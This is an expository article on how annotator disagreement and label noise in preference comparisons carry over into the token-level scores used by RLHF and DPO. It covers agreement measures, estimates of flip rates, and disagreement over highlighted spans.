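# How annotator disagreement and label noise carry over when preferences between responses become token-level scores

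## What does it mean to turn a preference between responses into scores for tokens?

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then adjust it toward answers that people like. For the adjustment, they usually use comparisons in which a person, called an annotator, reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. This family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotator judges each answer as a whole, but the model writes it in small pieces called tokens, and training has to raise or lower the probability of each token. Developers therefore have to convert the annotator's judgment into a score for every token, and any error in the judgment carries over into those scores.

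*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method for training on unreliable comparisons, uses a question about the capital of Australia as an example. One answer gives Canberra and adds that planners built it as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. The other gives Sydney, "as it is the largest city". An annotator picks the first. The resulting preference label records the question, the two answers and which one the annotator chose, but it doesn't mark "Canberra" as the word that mattered. Someone reading the label later cannot tell whether the annotator knew the fact, enjoyed the bit of history or just likes longer answers.

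### From a click to a score

In the classical version of RLHF, developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. Annotators never supply that number, so the developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

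$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The margin is the score of $y_w$ minus the score of $y_l$. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is 50% when the margin is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ over all the labels.

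The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, or margin, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The margin is also the only way the formula represents disagreement. If 73% of annotators choose Canberra and 27% choose Sydney, the best-fitting margin is about 1, regardless of why the 27% chose Sydney.

### Why training has to act on tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

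$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. There is no separate dial for the response as a whole. To make the Canberra answer more likely, training has to make at least some of its tokens more likely in their places.

Classical RLHF scores tokens indirectly. The reward model gives its score only at the last token, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then estimates what each earlier token contributed. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction because the reward treats the response as a single action, while the optimization runs token by token.

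Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, makes the sum over tokens explicit. It drops the separate reward model. The RLHF objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training. For the model that best satisfies this objective, one can solve for the reward. It equals the scaled log-ratio of the response's probability under the two models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the margin. What is left is the implicit reward:

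$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term on the right is a token score. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalizes drift from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability has tripled since the start of training has a score of 0.11, and one whose probability has halved has a score of −0.07.

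DPO puts this sum into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes the same loss as before. Writing *m* for the margin, each training step moves the model in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

The factor in front is the same for every token in the pair. At the start of training, it is $\beta/2$ for both "Canberra" and "compromise".

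In the Australian pair, both answers open with "The capital of Australia is". Those tokens follow identical text in both responses, so their terms are equal and cancel. If the annotator had compared two bare sentences that ended at the city's name, the label would have applied almost entirely to "Canberra" and "Sydney", as one would want. In the longer versions, everything after the name differs too, and the clause about the largest city is pushed down in the same way as the word "Sydney". Zhu and colleagues think this is unfair to the clause, which they describe as fluent and not directly responsible for the error. One could answer that the clause deserves some of the blame because it is a bad reason for calling a city the capital. Two people can therefore agree about which response is better and still disagree about which part of the worse one is at fault.

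### Slips, standards and shared bias

Now suppose the annotator chose the Sydney response instead. The label would be the same whether the annotator made a careless mistake, applied a different standard, or had a bias that most other annotators share.

A slip is a misclick, a skimmed paragraph or a misread instruction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) calls these annotation errors and notes that better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface can often reduce them. The simplest model of slips assumes a constant flip rate ε, so every label has the same probability of being the reverse of the correct one. A second model, which Zhu and colleagues also use, makes flips more likely when the two responses are close in quality.

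If annotators make mistakes independently, a majority vote over more labels is wrong less often. When each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 1%.

One way to tell a slip from a considered view is to go back to the annotator. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations held up. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer defended it. This method works only if annotators have a settled view that they can find by reflecting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on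 three occasions. It is hard to say which score was a slip, and all three may be what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers that people give because someone asked.

Annotators can also disagree because they apply different standards. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a factual question with two defensible answers, the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Two careful annotators can therefore choose different years without either making a mistake.

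Annotators also disagree about answers to ordinary questions because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, with one answer of 356 words and another of 53. They traced most of the disagreements they examined to things like length, format and unclear prompts rather than to errors. Many researchers now call such disagreement human label variation, a term that goes back to Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022).

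When people disagree about which response is better, collecting more labels also helps, but it shows how they split, say 60 to 40, rather than which answer is right. A majority vote then discards the 40 percent's preference. A developer who wants to respect the split has to keep the individual labels, train different models for different users, or have the model ask what the user wants.

A shared bias is the worst of these for anyone who relies on collecting more labels, because adding annotators can make the majority more likely to be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar biases: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer fluent wrong answers to halting right ones. Suppose the Sydney answer sounds so confident that 60% of annotators prefer it. A majority vote among eleven annotators is then wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101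 is wrong about 98% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to annotators who work under sustained stress. Averaging reduces the effect if stress shifts their choices in random directions, but the effect carries over into the reward model if stress shifts them all the same way. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet reported a measured effect.

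A shared bias will not show up as a poor fit to the data. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that if annotators add a consistent bonus for a familiar format to their judgment of quality, Bradley-Terry scores can represent the resulting choices exactly, with each score equal to quality plus the bonus. The remedies that the textbook suggests, such as fact-checking, expert annotators and comparisons that control for length, all change what annotators see or who they are, rather than adding more labels of the same kind.

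These categories overlap. In a dataset of harm ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So what looked like noise in individuals was skewed toward leniency in the aggregate. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. It also remains unclear whether the filtering would produce a better reward model.

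A dataset also cannot settle what role its annotators should play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule a label they dislike. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, which makes a dissenting label closer to a vote than to an error. The label "1963" could be noise in the first role and a legitimate minority position in the last.

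### Measuring agreement

How often annotators actually agree is the next section's subject, but the two usual measures need explaining first. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who choose at random also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect if each annotator kept their own overall proportions but labelled independently of the other. Take two annotators who compare the same 100 pairs of responses:

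| | Annotator 2 prefers the first response | Annotator 2 prefers the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 prefers the first response | 35 | 15 |
| Annotator 1 prefers the second response | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so $p_o = 0.70$. Each prefers the first response half the time, so chance alone would give $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. Kappa is therefore 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the level generally considered acceptable and 0.8 as strong agreement.

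Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if one label is much more common than the other. This matters a great deal for tokens and reasoning steps, because most of them are usually fine. Suppose two annotators check 100 reasoning steps and each marks 5 as wrong, with only one step in common. They agree on 92 steps, but they would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three experts reviewed annotated records of AI systems at work. Their raw agreement was 92.6% and their kappa 0.067, because nearly all the labels were "correct". Both figures are valid, since the experts did agree that most things were fine, but the sample contained so few faults that kappa was based on very little evidence.

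You can't tell from either measure why people disagree. If every annotator has the same standards and a flip rate of 20%, two annotators drawn at random agree on 68% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.36 in a balanced set like the one in the table. Both figures are the same if nobody makes mistakes but, on each pair, a fifth of annotators hold a different standard from the rest. A bias that everyone shares raises both figures. Coyne adds that high agreement is a sensible target only when annotators are supposed to agree on something, such as a fact or the designers' policy. If they are there to represent a divided public, low agreement may be the correct result.

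### One bit and several hundred numbers

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and often less. If one label in five is reversed, each label carries at most about 0.28 bits about which response is better. Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. If annotators miss the error altogether, their choices split evenly and carry no information about quality, but under the Bradley-Terry model an even split means the responses are nearly equal in value.

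The AI company Thinking Machines did a similar count in *LoRA Without Regret* for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. At one bit per attempt, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 bits, and each attempt can run to thousands of tokens. Preference labels are a different kind of feedback, but the ratio of bits to tokens is similar.

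A pair of 200-token responses has 400 token scores, but the label bears only on the sum of the scores in one response minus the sum in the other. If the scores in one answer add up to 0.3, the probability of the label is the same whether "Canberra" has the whole 0.3 or fifteen tokens have 0.02 each. Many labels together constrain the individual scores more, since "Canberra" will appear in other winning answers with different words around it. How much more depends on how the model generalizes from one sentence to another, which annotators don't determine. The annotator provides about one bit per pair and training uses hundreds of scores, so the rest of the information has to come from the assumptions of the method that divides the label among tokens. The following sections examine how those assumptions affect slips, honest differences in standards, and biases that most annotators share.

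## How often do annotators disagree about whole responses, and why?

In recent studies where annotators had to choose one of two texts, two annotators agreed about 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. The rate depends heavily on the task, and also on how researchers treat ties and which labels they discard before calculating it.

### Measured agreement

One early figure that people still quote for annotator agreement is 62.7%, from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). Four people compared 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and could pick either answer or call them equal. The researchers compared one person's choice with the majority view of the other three, and gave half a point when only one of the two was "equal". A majority is steadier than a single person, so 62.7% isn't the rate at which two people agree.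 Because of the half points, someone who picked among the three options at random would also score at least 50% on average.

The other figure, about 60%, comes from *UltraFeedback* by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), which introduced a large dataset labelled by GPT-4. Three students judged 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with them 59.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other on 54.7% to 58.1% of pairs. If the three options are equally common, chance agreement is 33%, compared with 50% for a balanced two-way choice. Agreement of 56% then gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.34, higher than the 0.26 for 63% agreement on the two-way choice.

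The largest of the recent studies, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), covers long research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428 overall and ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation.

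Annotators agree less when there is less they can check. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three annotators chose between replies in emotional conversations and agreed 57.6% of the time on average. One pair agreed 49.1% of the time, slightly less than chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56.0% of the time, in a sample of 288 that had passed both attention checks. These tasks differ too much from the 2023 ones to show a trend, but there is no sign that better chatbots have made people agree more. Perhaps we shouldn't expect them to, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

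The way ties are counted can greatly change the measured rate of agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one annotator who agreed less with the rest. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 (another chance-corrected measure, read much like kappa). In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which used 150 comparisons of research ideas, has a more extreme case. Two people who judged the same comparison gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. Counting only opposite verdicts as disagreement would therefore raise the agreement rate to 90%, but by that measure an annotator who always called a tie would never disagree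 with anyone.

Many preference datasets don't allow ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) forced a choice so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Three to five people graded each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Their weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), a larger successor from the same team with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators, used similar filtering and reports a kappa of 0.890.

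Keeping only the three most similar labels can produce agreement even when the labels are random. If five people choose their labels by tossing coins, at least three of the coins always match, so the three labels kept agree perfectly. The filtered data may well be better for training, but the relevant figure for how often people agree is 0.489, not the 0.89 measured after filtering.

### What if all disagreement were error?

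Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that annotators err independently, all with the same flip rate ε. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2P(\text{agree})-1}}{2}$$

If two people agree on 63% of binary choices, ε is about 0.245, so roughly one label in four is wrong. The table lists ε for the recent two-way studies and how often a majority of three such annotators would be wrong.

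| Task | Agreement | Implied flip rate ε | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 71.4% | 0.173 | 8% |
| The older rule of thumb | 63% | 0.245 | 15% |
| Emotional conversations | 57.6% | 0.305 | 22% |
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 0.327 | 25% |

A model can match experts more often than they match each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* makes the common mistake of treating the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. By the calculation above, if all disagreement is error, a model that always picked the correct report would match a single expert 83% of the time and a majority of three 92% of the time. The ceiling is above 71.4% even if the disagreement is a matter of taste, because a model can always predict the more popular choice, while a randomly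 chosen expert sometimes makes the less popular one. In the persuasion study, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, although two people matched each other only 56.0% of the time.

### Errors or differences in taste?

The calculation assumes that every pair has one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets whose creators usually publish only a combined label for each pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four of 189 annotators. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators from a pool of about 1,000, who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs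 and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one response while at least one other strongly preferred the alternative.

They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
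|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
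| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) is an example of an unclear task. One response gives a speech in the character of a server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input, and both are fair readings of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that unclear tasks or matters of style influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Even the "errors" class refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, not to misclicks.

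This is good evidence against treating every minority label as a mistake, but it doesn't show that the annotators had stable preferences. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts rather than asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also based their list of causes only on pairs that annotators disagreed about. Differences in length and format are also common in pairs that annotators agree on, so finding one in a disputed pair doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement.

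Asking the same person again is a more direct check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Because each participant was compared only with themselves, the changes reflect inconsistency within one person. By the formula above, 68.0% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 0.20, or somewhat less if some of the changes were to "about the same".

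If that rate held elsewhere, most disagreement between people could be inconsistency too. Suppose each annotator has a settled preference on every pair but records the reverse 20% of the time. If two annotators agree on 63% of pairs, their settled preferences differ on only about 14%. The 20% and 63% figures come from different tasks, and the second comes from ten people, so this is only an illustration. Still, it is a reason to hesitate before attributing most disagreement to differences in values.

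The two findings are compatible, because a disagreement can be about style, as Zhang and colleagues say, and still be unstable. An annotator without strong views on length may prefer the long answer one day and the short one another.

Retesting can also miss disagreement caused by an unclear instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators can read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator may apply one reading consistently, so asking them again won't reveal that their readings differ. The remedy is a clearer instruction rather than a model of different users.

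### Noise that depends on the item

The flip-rate calculation also assumes uniform noise, which means the same flip rate for every pair. The alternative is item-dependent noise, which researchers also call instance-dependent. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, define it as an error probability that varies with the text:

$$\rho(x) = P(r \neq r^* \mid x)$$

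Here *x* is the prompt with its response, *r* is the recorded label and *r\** is the true one. The expected training loss on an item is (1 − ρ(x)) times the loss for the true label plus ρ(x) times the loss for a wrong one. The true label gets nearly all the weight when ρ(x) is near zero, but if there are only two possible labels and ρ(x) is near one half, both get about equal weight.

Two datasets can have the same average error rate but different rates of agreement between annotators, depending on how the errors are spread across pairs. Suppose that in one dataset every label has a 25% chance of being wrong, while in the other, half the pairs are so easy that nobody errs and the rest are so hard that everyone guesses. A quarter of the labels are wrong in both, but two annotators agree 62.5% of the time in the first and 75% in the second. The uniform formula, which assumes every label is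 equally likely to be wrong, would put the second dataset's error rate at about 15% instead of 25%. In general, this formula gives the smallest average error rate that fits the observed agreement. With 63% agreement, the average ranges from 24.5%, if errors are spread evenly, to 37%, if they all fall on pairs where people guess.

It is hard to tell from the labels which case applies. With two options and three annotators per pair, the pairwise agreement rate determines the share of unanimous pairs, however the errors are spread. For the research reports, 71.4% agreement implies 57.1% unanimity, and the measured figure was 57.8%. Telling the cases apart requires at least four labels per pair, or repeated judgments from the same person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that very few public datasets have several annotations per item, and HelpSteer2,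 one of the two datasets it uses, doesn't identify the annotators.

Some evidence suggests that noise depends on the item. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts. In the retest, people chose the same answer again in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had called it "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance.

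*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger test, using 7,165 individual labels from HelpSteer3. Each time, it held out one annotator on a pair where the others agreed on which response was better. The held-out annotator chose the same response 96.35% of the time when the others had a weak preference, and 100% of the time when their preference was moderate or strong. The test is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had already dropped every pair whose labels were more than two grades apart. If two annotators choose grade 2, "better", anyone who picks the other response is at least three grades away, so the filter guarantees the 100% figure.

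### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Repeated labels are scarce, so researchers often estimate noise with an algorithm. Pan and colleagues did this for five well-known datasets. They estimated the noise at 38.97% for HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons from Anthropic, and 47.77% for SHP, which takes its preferences from votes on an online forum. Their estimates were much lower for UltraFeedback (6.09%), HelpSteer (3.58%) and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%).

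The noise estimate comes from a program called Cleanlab. The user trains a classifier to predict the labels from the text, then applies it to items left out of its training data. Cleanlab flags an item when the classifier gives some label other than the recorded one a probability at least as high as the average it gives that label on items that carry it. The estimate is the share of items flagged, which for HH-RLHF is 125,334 out of 321,600, or about 39%.

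A flag means that a classifier's prediction conflicts with a label, but the label can be correct. This is especially likely when the classifier sees one response at a time, as it does here. The 321,600 items in HH-RLHF are single responses, two from each of 160,800 comparisons, but whether a response was labeled better depends on the response it was compared with. If annotators never erred, response quality were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and pairings were random, a response of quality 0.7 would win 70% of its comparisons and lose 30%. A perfect judge of single responses would call it good every time, contradicting 30% of that response's labels. Averaged over all responses, the judge would contradict 25% of labels, even though every label was correct. Cleanlab would flag fewer because it flags only the clearer conflicts, but it would still flag some.

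The high estimates are also too high to be rates of random error. If 47.77% of the labels in SHP were random reversals, no model could match more than about 52% of them, but a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's labels matched 68.4%. On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a flip rate of 39% would allow at most 61%, and the same model matched 66.7%.

Low estimates are no more reliable as a count of mistakes. If annotators share a bias toward long answers, a classifier will learn it, agree with the biased labels and flag none of them. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so errors in them aren't human mistakes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a different method on that dataset, comparing its preferences with those of an independently trained reward model. The two agreed on about 75% of pairs, which left about 25% suspect, rather than 6%. Training without the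 suspect pairs improved results on almost all benchmarks, so the method is useful for cleaning data, whatever share of the removed labels was wrong.

### What reward models do with divided pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair on which annotators split evenly should end up with a margin near zero. To check whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on the majority label for each pair or on every individual label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

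When annotators disagree about which response is better, a model trained on their combined labels can still score one well above the other. One such model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5, gave the two responses scores that differed by 1.57 on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When their preferences diverged, the average difference was 1.22, and it rose to 1.34 on the most divided pairs, where each response had a strong supporter. Any method that divides such a score among tokens therefore starts from a fairly clear preference, even when the annotators did not agree on one.

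The researchers also tested whether a small margin between two responses' scores indicates that annotators disagreed about the pair. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen undivided one. Guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on every individual label scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, so keeping the minority's labels in the training data was not enough to make a small margin a sign of disagreement. A likely reason is that the features that divide people, such as a big difference in length, also produce a big difference in score.

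Zhang and colleagues improved results somewhat by having the model predict a mean and a variance for each response instead of one number. The variance represents how much annotators differ. This change raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without making the model less accurate at predicting individual choices. A version that predicted the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate. Even the best of these models ranks a divided pair above an undivided one only about two times in three.

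Replacing the reward model with a language model judge doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, the judge Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on one and 73.8% of pairs where they were divided.

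## Do annotators agree on which words or steps decided the matter?

Two annotators who agree that a response is bad often point to different parts of it, and they disagree more when they have to point more precisely. They usually agree on whether a sentence contains an error, but they seldom highlight exactly the same words. On hard physics problems, they name the same faulty step less than half the time.

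### Measuring agreement on a location

Suppose two people mark what is wrong with "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city". One highlights "Sydney". The other highlights everything from "Sydney" to the end. If only identical highlights count, they don't agree at all. One can also give partial credit with the F1 score, which is twice the number of words both people marked, divided by the total number of words each marked:

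$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2 \times 1}{1 + 7} = 0.25$$

If the question is whether the sentence contains an error, they agree completely. So the same two people can score 0, 0.25 or 1.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) explains that kappa doesn't work directly on free highlights because it requires a fixed list of items that both people label, while people who highlight freely decide how many marks to make and where. Researchers can create such a list by treating every word or sentence as an item. They can also use gamma, which pairs up two people's highlights as well as possible and then penalizes differences in position and category. Identical highlights give a gamma of 1. Experts who marked propaganda techniques in news articles reached 0.31 before they reconciled their marks, but they also had to choose among 18 categories, so some of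 that disagreement was about what to call a passage.

Two annotators are also less likely to mark exactly the same set of faults as the number of parts grows, even when they are reliable about each part. If they have an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each of 20 sentences, they agree on the full list of faulty sentences only 36% of the time. *PairPref* (2026), which tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, shows a similar drop. Its two annotators agreed on whether a stored preference applied in 99.25% of 400 situations, but they chose the same complete set of acceptable replies in only 62.0%.

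### Highlights in ordinary prose

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between agreement on whole responses and agreement on their parts. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written about a review, a news story, an encyclopedia page or a research paper. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list of 39, and chose the better answer. All four annotated the same 100 items. Their choices of the better answer had a kappa of 0.47, similar to other whole-response comparisons, but their agreement on exact spans and on the reasons attached to them was negligible.

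CH-Wang and colleagues reply that leaving a span unmarked does not mean disagreeing with someone who marked it. Nobody had told the annotators to mark every good and bad passage, so a person who skipped a passage might still accept someone else's complaint about it. Two people might also make nearly the same complaint but mark slightly different spans. The researchers therefore treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences rather than as noise.

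Much of the disagreement could come from annotators leaving faults unmarked. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response. If a response had ten faults that everyone would acknowledge, and each person marked 4.7 of them at random, two people would share only 47% of their marks. With 20 such faults, they would share 24%. Most of the remaining disagreement could come from where the highlights start and end. The highlights averaged about 80 words, and two people will rarely choose the same first and last word for a passage that long.

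Still, the reply is a guess about what annotators would say, because CH-Wang and colleagues didn't ask them. Kasner and colleagues did something similar in a different task. They reviewed 108 highlights made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The highlights were in computer-written texts, such as weather forecasts, that readers could check against the underlying data. Kasner and colleagues judged 49 highlights correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 had the wrong category, and 7 were impossible to decide. If the result is any guide, second readers would accept many of other people's marks but reject almost three in ten outright. The share may well be different for likes and dislikes, where there is no data to check against.

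If developers treat unmarked text as good in training, every fault that annotators missed becomes a labelling error. These errors all bias the labels in the same direction, since they record faulty text as acceptable. Developers could instead count a passage as faulty if any annotator marked it, which would recover many of the missed faults but also include everyone's mistaken marks.

Annotators agree more often on whether a fixed stretch of text contains a fault than on exactly where the fault starts and ends. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers assess short answers to factual questions. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, highlighted facts that were false or that they couldn't verify from the supplied passages, and noted whether information was missing. Two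 workers annotated each of 300 answers, and they seldom agreed on exact boundaries. But for 83% of sub-sentences, the stretches between commas or semicolons, they agreed on whether there was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. They agreed on whether there was a factual error for 92% of sentences, and on whether the answer was complete 85% of the time.

Those figures are not corrected for chance, but the paper's totals allow a rough correction. In the training labels, about 48% of sub-sentences had a fault of the first kind, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and 83% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.66. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so chance agreement on completeness would be 62.5% and kappa about 0.60. By this estimate, workers were at least as consistent in labeling parts of sentences as in judging whether a whole answer was complete.

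The conditions favoured agreement, though. Wu and colleagues picked 15 workers after reviewing about 70 qualification tests, and gave them a human-written reference answer. They also chose sub-sentences and sentences as units after seeing that workers agreed at those levels. When they prepared the training labels for irrelevance and repetition, they dropped highlights shorter than five words, which they thought were mostly uninformative or came from very strict workers.

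*BAIT* (2026) also compares the same annotators' agreement on whole texts and on words. Two annotators looked for nine kinds of cognitive bias triggers, such as appeals to what everyone else is doing, in 50 news articles. Averaged over the nine kinds, their kappa was 0.53 on whether an article contained a trigger, and their F1 was 0.50 on which words belonged to one. If most words are unmarked, word-level kappa is close to F1, so the two figures are roughly comparable, and agreement was only slightly lower on words than on articles. The researchers had defined the nine kinds in advance, while CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators could mark anything they liked or disliked. Agreement may depend more on how freely annotators can choose what to mark than on the size of the unit they label.

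### Training on marks that annotators don't share

Highlights can be useful for training even if annotators disagree about them. CH-Wang and colleagues returned each response to the model that wrote it, along with one annotator's highlights and reasons. The model rewrote one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. The researchers then paired each new version with the one before it and labeled the new version as preferred. This produced 277 chains of edits with 1,303 steps in all.

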